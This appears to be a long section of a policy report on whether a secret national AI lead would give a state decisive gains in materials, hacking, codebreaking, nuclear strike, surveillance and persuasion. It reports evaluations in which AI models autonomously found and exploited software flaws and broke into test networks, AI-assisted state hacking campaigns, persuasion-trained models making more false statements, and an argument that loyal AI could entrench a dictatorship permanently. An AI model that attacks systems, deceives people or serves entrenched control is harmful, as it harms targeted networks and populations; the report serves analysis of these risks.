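In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. A neural network trained on known crystals estimated the energy of each candidate, and researchers checked the promising ones with a standard physics calculation and fed the results back into training. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares this with the earlier rate of about 2,500 new stable structures a year. At that rate, finding 380,000 would have taken about 150 years.

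"Stable" here means only that a compound should not break down into other compounds. A stable compound may still be useless or impossible to make. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

In 17 days, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 predicted compounds, and its developers reported 41 successes. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had made no new materials. Its software had misread X-ray measurements, and about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the predictions assumed. The robots did mix and bake powders without human help, but, as the blog post *AI accelerating scientific discovery* notes,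 automation does not shorten the time needed in the furnace. At A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable structures.

Newer systems design materials with properties that the user requests. Microsoft described one such system, MatterGen, in January 2025. The company used it to generate designs for a material that strongly resists compression, and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made one of them. Its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that chemists had described essentially the same compound in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

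A widely quoted 2024 study, which reported that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, should not be used as evidence. An editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) reports that MIT, where the study's author worked, reviewed the study and has no confidence in its data.

Some of the better recent results come from drug design, where AI companies have worked with automated laboratories. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that Divergence Labs generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. Initial experiments found 23 that did one of the two jobs the company needed, and three of those seemed to do it better than the standard medicine. BigHat Biosciences combined Claude with laboratory robots and tested about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments in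 ten weeks. The best variant of one fragment bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original.

Materials researchers will find it harder to match the fast cycle of design and testing behind BigHat's result. Living cells can produce many different proteins by much the same method, but a new alloy or ceramic may need its own.

### Where scientists say the delay is

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists, 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

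In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, including about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Most physical scientists therefore named something else, so these figures support a testing bottleneck less strongly than they first appear to. The survey also did not measure the quality of AI's ideas, so a longer backlog could mean that many of them are poor.

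Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Chemists usually have to make a predicted material to check it, whereas mathematicians can check a proof on a computer.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic ChatGPT users and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which more than half saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and biological samples.

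These surveys and records describe AI that scientists can already buy. A hidden system might be much better at designing experiments, but it would need somewhere to run them.

### Eight years out of ten

Suppose a new alloy takes ten years to develop: two for design, five for making and testing samples, and three for scale-up and approval. If AI makes the design instant, eight years remain. The table shows what happens, in years, if other stages speed up too:

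| What changes | Design | Making and testing | Scale-up and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| AI makes design instant | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Robots also make testing twice as fast | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Robots make testing five times as fast | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Simulation replaces nine-tenths of testing | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Scale-up and approval also take half as long | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

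If AI makes design *a* times faster and robots make testing *b* times faster, the total time is 2/*a* + 5/*b* + 3. However much AI speeds up design, the total cannot fall below 5/*b* + 3.

A hidden lead in AI would therefore produce a fairly small lead in materials. Suppose China secretly has an AI that designs alloys instantly, and the United States gets an equally good one seven months later. If their laboratories are equally fast, China has the alloy seven months earlier. If Chinese robots also test five times as fast, China has it after four years and the United States after eight years and seven months. Of that lead of four years and seven months, four years come from the robots and seven months from the AI.

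The calculation understates AI's potential effect in one respect, because it treats the amount of testing as fixed. Laboratories spend much of their time on candidates that fail. If a laboratory can test 1,000 samples a year and one in 5,000 is good enough, the search will take five years on average. An AI that picked better candidates, so that one in 1,000 was good enough, would cut that to one year, even without robots.

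A hidden system may therefore be most valuable for choosing what to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a selection problem in which researchers must weigh how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test and how much the result would teach them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can improve the next experiment by comparing past results with proposed hypotheses on a scale no individual could match.

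### National programmes

Governments are trying to speed up laboratory work as well as design. The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. That is growth of about 7% a year. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said in February that a hundredfold acceleration of research is coming, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

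In July the department chose its first projects, in energy, basic science and national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297. Several concern materials:

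- Berkeley Lab is connecting AI to autonomous laboratories, and is combining structure prediction, rapid synthesis and microscopy to design alloys for extreme environments.
- The company behind *Mat3ra.com Selected for Three Projects* is building an AI system that designs semiconductor thin films and learns from each result.
- PNNL, a government laboratory in Washington State, helps to lead a network of automated biology laboratories. It expects the mission's combination of instruments, robots and AI to compress years of work into months, weeks or even hours.

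So far these are mostly plans. Berkeley Lab says the first-phase teams will test whether their methods speed up discovery. Zhang notes that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. If the reports are right and the money comes from ordinary laboratories, the mission could produce more ideas while reducing the country's ability to test them.

As part of Genesis, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, will work on classified AI, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). A Chinese analyst could reasonably see this as a hidden AI project for weapons materials, since the agency has some of the world's most powerful computers and employs many of the people who would know what to ask such an AI.

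China's science ministry and main research-funding agency started a national AI-for-science programme in March 2023. Later that year, chemists at the University of Science and Technology of China reported that a robot had analysed Martian meteorites and used them to make a catalyst for producing oxygen. The robot took six weeks to choose the catalyst from more than 3.7 million possible mixtures. The team said the work would have taken a human 2,000 years, but no chemist would try every mixture. In August 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan put science first among the fields that AI should transform.

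China's manufacturing capacity, which other countries can see, may give it a greater advantage than a secret lead in designing materials would. The country makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, so it already has the factories and engineers to turn a new battery material into a product.

### Could simulation replace the laboratory?

Someone who fears a hidden AI can reply that all these delays apply only to present-day AI. A far more capable system might predict a material's behaviour so well that its owner hardly needed to test it.

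Such jumps have precedents. Generous and colleagues note that accuracy on the hardest proteins in a regular prediction contest rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached within a few years. They also cite an AI weather model that ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. In both cases, AI quickly produced results that had required long experiments or huge calculations.

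Cheap checking would also lower the cost of searching for new materials. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. The agents can do this because a computer can check the answers. If simulations became reliable enough to check materials too, a state could search for alloys the same way in an ordinary-looking data centre.

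But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and weather models learn from decades of observations. Nobody has a comparable record of how new alloys crack after ten years in an engine, and chemists rarely publish recipes that failed. The Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. A state that wanted the missing data would have to build many such laboratories.

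Anthropic's estimates fall between these positions. Its *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and sets out scenarios for how much AI could accelerate research. According to Radar Digital's summary, *Anthropic* (2026), AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16, but with current technology the gain is about twofold in computational fields, and laboratory work limits the gain in biology and chemistry.

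A much better system would probably replace a large share of the early tests, which mostly weed out bad candidates. The late tests are harder to give up because they find failures that nobody thought to simulate. A government could take more risks in secret than a company, but armed forces don't usually trust new materials quickly. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

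### Which gains would matter, and which would stay hidden

The value of a secret material and the chance of keeping it secret vary a great deal by field:

| Field | What a state could gain | What would still be slow | How outsiders might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Drones and submarines that run longer; exports | Repeated charging tests; new factories | Buying a product and taking it apart |
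| Semiconductors | More compute, and so better AI | Building plants and reducing defects | New plants and equipment orders; examining chips |
| Alloys | Hotter engines, lighter armour, faster missiles | Tests of fatigue and corrosion | Recovered wreckage; unusual performance |
| Catalysts | Cheaper fuel and fertiliser; less need for scarce metals | Trials in full-sized plants | Unexpectedly cheap exports |
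| Propellants | Missiles with longer range | Safety and storage tests | Observed test flights |

Semiconductors would matter most to a hidden Chinese AI project, because better ones would ease its shortage of chips. But chip factories are among the largest and most complicated in the world, and their products reach the public. When the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone in September 2023, it found a Chinese-made processor more advanced than US officials had expected.

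Catalysts are easier to hide. Chemical companies have long guarded them as trade secrets, and a better one might fit into an existing plant with little visible change from outside. A state could earn money from one for years while rivals attributed its low prices to subsidies.

Some military materials have stayed secret for decades. The United States has never revealed the composition of Fogbank, a material used in some of its warheads. Fogbank also shows why a design is not enough to produce a material. Production stopped in about 1989, and when engineers tried to restart it in the 2000s, the new batches did not work properly because the modern process removed an impurity that the material needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so an AI with all their written instructions might have made the same mistake.

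Chemical weapons are a special case because almost every state has joined a treaty banning them. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, think AI could make harmful chemicals easier to discover but could also improve detection and inspection. The treaty covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists, so a new one would be illegal from the start. Routine inspections might miss it, however, because they concentrate on declared sites and listed chemicals. Still, a major power with a large chemical industry could make such weapons without advanced AI, so a hidden system would add less to its power here than in semiconductors.

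### Signs of hidden progress

Generous and colleagues warn that the absence of announced breakthroughs "should not provide comfort", because countries would keep any strategic discovery secret. This is true of designs, which may leave no trace outside a computer, but less so of materials in use. A state would need plants, suppliers and test flights to equip its air force with new engines, so if other countries saw none of these, they could be fairly confident that it had not yet secretly done so.

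A sudden fall in patent filings could be an early sign of a secret AI. If Chinese battery companies kept hiring chemists but stopped filing patents on one type of battery, a foreign government should want to know why. But patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months, so the fall would be noticed late. Many governments also keep some patents secret. The United States has about 6,000 secrecy orders in force, and China has a separate system for defence patents.

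Orders for furnaces, X-ray instruments, laboratory robots or rare metals would show up sooner. A state that wanted to test thousands of new alloys a month would need a lot of this equipment, but so would a university or an honest national programme, and Genesis laboratories will be buying much the same things. An order is more suspicious if the buyer has no obvious product or wants large amounts of an element that no known process uses.

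New factories are the clearest sign, though they appear last. An unexplained factory next to a chemical plant could be making almost anything, but analysts would know where to look. If the alloy in the example followed the third row of the table, its owner would spend two and a half years on laboratory work, then three on scale-up and approval. Rivals that spotted the factory early in the second stage would have a few years to respond.

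### What would settle the question

AI developers could test whether simulation can replace laboratory experiments. Companies and government laboratories hold many unpublished measurements of how materials crack, corrode or lose charge, and developers could have their best models, including unreleased ones, predict these results. If a model's errors were no larger than the differences between two laboratories testing the same sample, it could replace many of those tests, and the US government would have to assume that a rival's secret model could too. If the errors were much larger for materials unlike any in the training data, a rival with a secret model would still depend on its own laboratories.

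Genesis could provide the rest of the answer by recording how many AI-designed materials pass or fail each stage and how long each stage takes. If its automated laboratories cut testing from years to months, a Chinese project with similar laboratories could probably do the same. American intelligence agencies would then learn more about China's progress by counting its laboratory robots than by estimating how capable its AI was.

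## Possible uses in war and social control

A hidden lead in AI would matter soonest in hacking and codebreaking, because a state could exploit a flaw in a rival's software the same day its AI found it. The lead would matter later in weapons, which have to be built. A new alloy, for example, takes years to get from the laboratory into an aircraft. Even then, the lead might never be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. A government could start using its AI for social control at once, with the cameras and police records it already has.

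### Hacking

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's Mythos did both without human help. It exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the preview version solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time. No model could solve these puzzles before April 2025. The preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

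An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about 15 tests and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its improvement at finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may simply have searched harder. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned.

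The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them helps to explain Chinese claims of parity. In June, Zhou Hongyi's firm 360 presented a tool he called China's version of Mythos. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company claimed to have found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that Z.ai also claimed parity for GLM-5.2, and that researchers found it could match Mythos at finding bugs if they gave it extra prompts. Yet Kimi K3, which is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, never gained full control of a target in the July exploit tests. China could be roughly level at finding flaws and still months behind at using them.

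That gap of months may not last. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos first did it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, although the testers had planted no route for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run at 15.4 hours and $168. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a head start. Even so, GPT-5.6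 Sol's failure suggests that a fairly small lead can decide whether an attack works.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned of such a jump on 22 June. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the alliance's cyber agencies said they expected AI to transform attack and defence within months. Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had improved faster than the agencies anticipated. The statement gives general advice to business leaders and names no country as a threat, so it is not evidence of a hidden system. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that the Chinese may well have very good systems in private, but he offered no evidence.

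Beijing has the same worry about American models. Zhou warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan Chinese software with Mythos while China had nothing equivalent. In September China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a disruptive change in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

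### What a secret hacking system would give away

Hackers linked to China already use AI agents, and they do not seem to need a secret model. Over 11 days from 17 October, a group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used a tool called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of them. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the tool ran mostly on DeepSeek's models, that a human operator stepped in at decision points, and that the techniques were familiar.

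In December American officials said they suspected China-linked hackers of using the same tool, ARTEX, to breach networks used by the CIA and FBI. China's embassy denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that a Chinese engineer had released ARTEX publicly in the summer, and that it typically tries known flaws that victims have not fixed. Breaches like these are alarming, but they are very weak evidence of a hidden frontier system, because a public tool was enough to carry them out.

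CrowdStrike exposed Vapor Panda's campaign within about two weeks. But finding an attack is easier than judging how capable the AI behind it was. If a secret system used only familiar methods, its work might look like that of a large team with ordinary tools. A new technique would reveal much more about the system's capability, and defenders who recovered it could repair the flaw it exploited. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI also makes Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

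An unused flaw can lose its value too. Suppose a hidden system finds 1,000 flaws in American software, and American companies with their own AI find and repair 20% of the remaining ones each month. After six months, about 262 are left. A rival that saves its flaws for a war may find that most of them no longer work. It could instead use them early to get inside a network and then wait. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that many experts think China already does this in critical networks so that it could disrupt them during a conflict.

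Defenders can usually recover from a cyberattack. In 2017 NotPetya, destructive software that the Russian military had aimed at Ukraine, spread to the shipping company Maersk. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, partly because one copy of a vital directory had survived on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. But an air force trying to respond to an invasion of Taiwan might not have ten days to recover.

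### Codebreaking

Codebreaking is easier to hide than hacking because reading a copied message does not change it. On 2 December, American officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). A rival's secret AI might find such weaknesses too, and its owner would have no reason to tell anyone.

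A state that used a secret AI to read a rival's messages might give itself away by acting on them. Britain faced this problem in the Second World War and often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy that codebreakers had already located, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. The British public did not learn about the codebreaking until 1974.

New encryption allows only a partial recovery because it protects future messages but not encrypted data that a rival has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are already storing such data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

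### Planning and autonomous weapons

Armies can also use AI to sort through intelligence and plan operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes an American army corps that used a system called Maven to combine data from many sensors and suggest targets. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had spent years practising with the software and getting its developers to improve it.

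A hidden model would also need access to secret data, and officers would have to learn when to trust it. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its employees, which suggests that a military may have to involve many people. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) identifies more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards by China's military from 2023 and 2024. Such records would show that Chinese officers were adopting AI, though they might not show which model they were using.

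The first battle might not expose a secret planning system, because the system's successes could look like good generalship or the work of a spy. The other side could recover by moving its forces, using decoys and changing its plans, provided it had not already lost too much.

Autonomous weapons take longer to field because they have to be manufactured. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline. An AI could quickly design a better drone, but that would do little to relieve a shortage of motors, batteries or trained crews.

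A state that already has the hardware could move faster. China makes most of the world's small drones, and better software could turn a large existing stock into a more dangerous force without new factories or any other change visible to satellites. After the first attack, defenders could study the drones' behaviour and wreckage and adapt. In Ukraine, both sides learned to jam radio-controlled drones. Russia responded in 2024 with drones guided through a long optical fibre, and Ukraine soon built its own.

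### Could a hidden system defeat nuclear deterrence?

As Katzke and Futerman point out, an AI lead cannot be decisive against a nuclear power that can still retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit the threat of retaliation with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. A war that began with such a strike could be over within hours.

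Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they doubt AI would easily let a state escape retaliation. The attacker would have to find and destroy its rival's weapons, stop the rival's leaders from ordering their use, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

An attacker would need to find and destroy every weapon. The table shows the chance of doing so if each attack succeeds or fails independently. Eight is roughly the number of American missile submarines at sea on an ordinary day, and 100 is a round figure for the number of mobile launchers in a country such as China.

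| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 8 submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 66% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One surviving American submarine could fire about 90 warheads. Attacks on individual submarines would not really be independent, since a new detection method might find all of them or none. Success would therefore depend on whether the method works, and, as Fearon argues, nobody could realistically rehearse such an attack.

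Water is the main obstacle to finding submarines. It blocks radar and most radio signals, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are very quiet. Suppose they patrol an area of ocean the size of Canada, about 10 million square kilometres, and a sensor can detect one from 10 kilometres away. Covering the area would take about 32,000 sensors. An AI that was better at separating a submarine's sound from background noise might double the range and cut the number to about 8,000. The rival state would still need those thousands of sensors, and the United States would probably notice them.

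Launchers on land are easier to see than submarines, but they can move. During a missile's half-hour flight, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could get anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, if the roads allowed it. The attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher and redirect the missile, while the defender used tunnels, clouds and decoys to hide it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks. William Rosenau's 2001 RAND study, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, found no confirmed case of an aircraft destroying one. Satellites and image recognition have improved a lot since then, so AI probably endangers China's launchers more than America's submarines.

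A cyberattack on the command system would avoid the search, but nuclear states have prepared for their leaders to be killed or cut off. Each British missile submarine carries instructions for that situation in a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which a hacker can't alter remotely. The United States has airborne command posts, and the Soviet Union built a system that could pass on a launch order if the leadership was destroyed. A hidden AI might disable some of these arrangements, but a state that attacked without finding them all would risk its own destruction.

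Stopping a large missile attack would take a very large number of interceptors. The United States has 44, in Alaska and California, meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. If China fired two interceptors at each of 1,000 American warheads, it would need 2,000 interceptors. Even if it stopped 95% of the warheads, 50 would get through. If each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, China would need 20,000 interceptors. Decoys work well in space because, with no air to slow it, a light balloon travels just like a heavy warhead. Better AI could help tell them apart, but only if its sensors picked up some difference.

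The attacker could also combine these methods. If a first strike destroyed 95% of 1,000 warheads and missile defence stopped 90% of the rest, five would get through. No sane government would accept the loss of five cities for a chance at dominance, but one that thought it was about to be attacked might. The attack would reveal the secret AI whether or not it succeeded. Success would leave the victim no chance to recover, and failure would probably destroy the attacker too.

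Believing that a rival has a hidden AI system could make nuclear war more likely, even if the belief is false. Geist and Lohn (2018), in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly connects beliefs about technological progress to the risks states will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces. A government that thought its missiles had become easy to find might build more of them, prepare to launch on warning, or let machines speed up the decision to launch.

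*Foreign Affairs* warns that AI in an early-warning system could detect a pattern that isn't there or be misled by false data, and argues that humans must stay in control. Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen supports that principle for military decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nuclear states have no agreed definitions or rules for applying it.

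### Surveillance, prediction and persuasion

A government that wants to control its own population can track people more easily than it can track submarines. Facial recognition turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from identity photographs. Software can then connect the person to phone records, travel bookings and purchases. In Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police used such a system to decide whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the system's app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that officers were told to investigate people who used too much electricity or seldom used their front door.

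Those are very poor predictors of dissent, but a police state can tolerate false alarms. If 93% of suspects are innocent, an intelligence agency searching for a hidden data centre wastes its effort, but a government that wants to frighten people may not mind questioning every suspect.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that surveillance reduces unrest. It compares nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of unrest. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI and cameras. To test whether the purchases worked, the study uses the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than it did elsewhere.

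This is good evidence of some effect, though it is indirect, because a place that buys more cameras may also tighten its policing in other ways. The effect also has limits. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later used phone data to trace some of the protesters.

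Firms that won a government contract also benefited, producing about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers. A repressive state can therefore help build the industry that supplies it, even without a secret lead.

Persuasion could make some of this surveillance unnecessary. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the more persuasive models made more false statements. These were short conversations in a country where people could easily check what they had read. A state that controlled both the chatbot and the news would find persuasion much easier, though people who know about this control may trust the state less.

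### Language models as censors and police assistants

Older censorship software looks for banned words, so people evade it with jokes, puns and historical references. A language model can catch more of these because it responds to the meaning of a whole passage. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset with 133,000 examples of content for a language model to flag. The examples included complaints about corrupt police, discussion of Taiwan, and an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which can refer to a leader losing power. The latest entries were from December 2024, so somebody was working on such a system recently, but the leak did not show who was using it or how well it worked.

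*The Party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) found that China uses AI throughout its censorship and criminal justice systems, from surveillance to courts and prisons. It also described efforts to build language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which would let the authorities monitor people who had been partly protected because too few censors spoke their language. The institute receives money from the Australian government, which has disputes with Beijing, but much of the report's evidence comes from Chinese companies and official documents.

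In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking Uyghurs by comparing their travel bookings with police records. The company banned the account. The request does not prove that anyone built the system. It suggests that the Chinese police did not have a better chatbot, but a local office may know nothing about what a secret agency in Beijing has.

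A more capable hidden model would mostly increase how much surveillance material a government could examine. A government can already record far more conversations than its officers can read. With enough chips, one model could read them all, track each person's history and pick out the few people able to organise others. But reading a billion people's messages every day would take a lot of compute, and the chips doing it could not train the next model at the same time.

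### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

Dictators lose power when they die, when soldiers refuse to shoot, when officials plot against them, when crowds grow too large to arrest, or when foreign armies invade. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove all of these threats to a regime. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials, and would not rebel if their developers had made them reliably loyal. Copies of these systems could keep enforcing the ruler's aims after his death. If the regime also dominated every other country, nobody outside could overthrow it, and it could in principle last for millions of years.

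This argument depends on two things that nobody has: a way to guarantee that a very capable AI stays loyal, and a lasting advantage over all other states. American companies have not managed to guarantee loyalty even in their present models. Without such an advantage, the regime would still face foreign competition, although AI might keep it in power for decades longer. A ruler who replaced thousands of officers with machines would also depend heavily on the few engineers who controlled them.

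Another objection, made in *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), is that rulers who silence people also distort the data their AI systems learn from. In a democracy, leaders learn that a policy is failing through elections and a free press. An authoritarian government gets less of this information, and an AI trained on what frightened people say in public may reinforce what the government already believes.

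The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this claim in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using Chinese censorship data. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate an AI censor became, because people had hidden what they thought. It did worst in a crisis, when people suddenly began to speak openly and the government needed it most. Adding more data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

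A more capable system might get around the distortion by relying less on what people say in public and more on their spending, movements and private messages, which could reveal a good deal about what they think. Chinese laboratories also train their models largely on the foreign internet, and Yang's experiment suggests that a censor can learn there what people at home no longer dare to write.

Bad information may not bring a dictator down. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite a famine and repeated economic failure. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect an AI-supported dictatorship to make serious mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall.

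### Can control of a population be secret, and why would other states care?

A government could hardly hide that it was watching a whole population. People can see cameras, notice when their posts disappear and hear about their neighbours' arrests. Surveillance also controls people largely through their fear of being watched, so the government has a reason to let them know about it. Beraja and colleagues could study Chinese purchases because the contracts were public.

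A state can hide the capability of the AI behind its surveillance cameras much more easily than the cameras themselves. Outsiders who saw fewer protests might not know whether a new model had helped the state predict and prevent them, the police had made more arrests, or people had become more satisfied. A state could hide persuasion most easily of all, and a chatbot would probably be more persuasive if people thought it was neutral.

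Other states have practical reasons to care, besides concern for the people under surveillance. A ruler who does not fear protest could fight a longer war or hold out against sanctions. He might also start a war by mistake if his AI told him what he wanted to hear. Governments can also export the tools. In separate research, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial-recognition AI in years of unrest.

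The same methods work on foreigners. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that used AI to plan propaganda. The documents showed that GoLaxy had collected profiles of 117 members of the American Congress. The company denied wrongdoing. If a much stronger system sent a different argument to each of those politicians' voters, journalists might have no single false story to expose.

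Chinese leaders fear that such influence could be used against China. In his September article, Chen Yixin listed six dangers from AI. The first was the threat to China's political system and ideology, including rumours that hostile forces could fabricate cheaply and in large numbers. An unreleased American model unusually good at persuasion might therefore alarm Beijing as much as one good at hacking, even if its developer had built it to sell advertisements.

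## Does not knowing favour racing or restraint?

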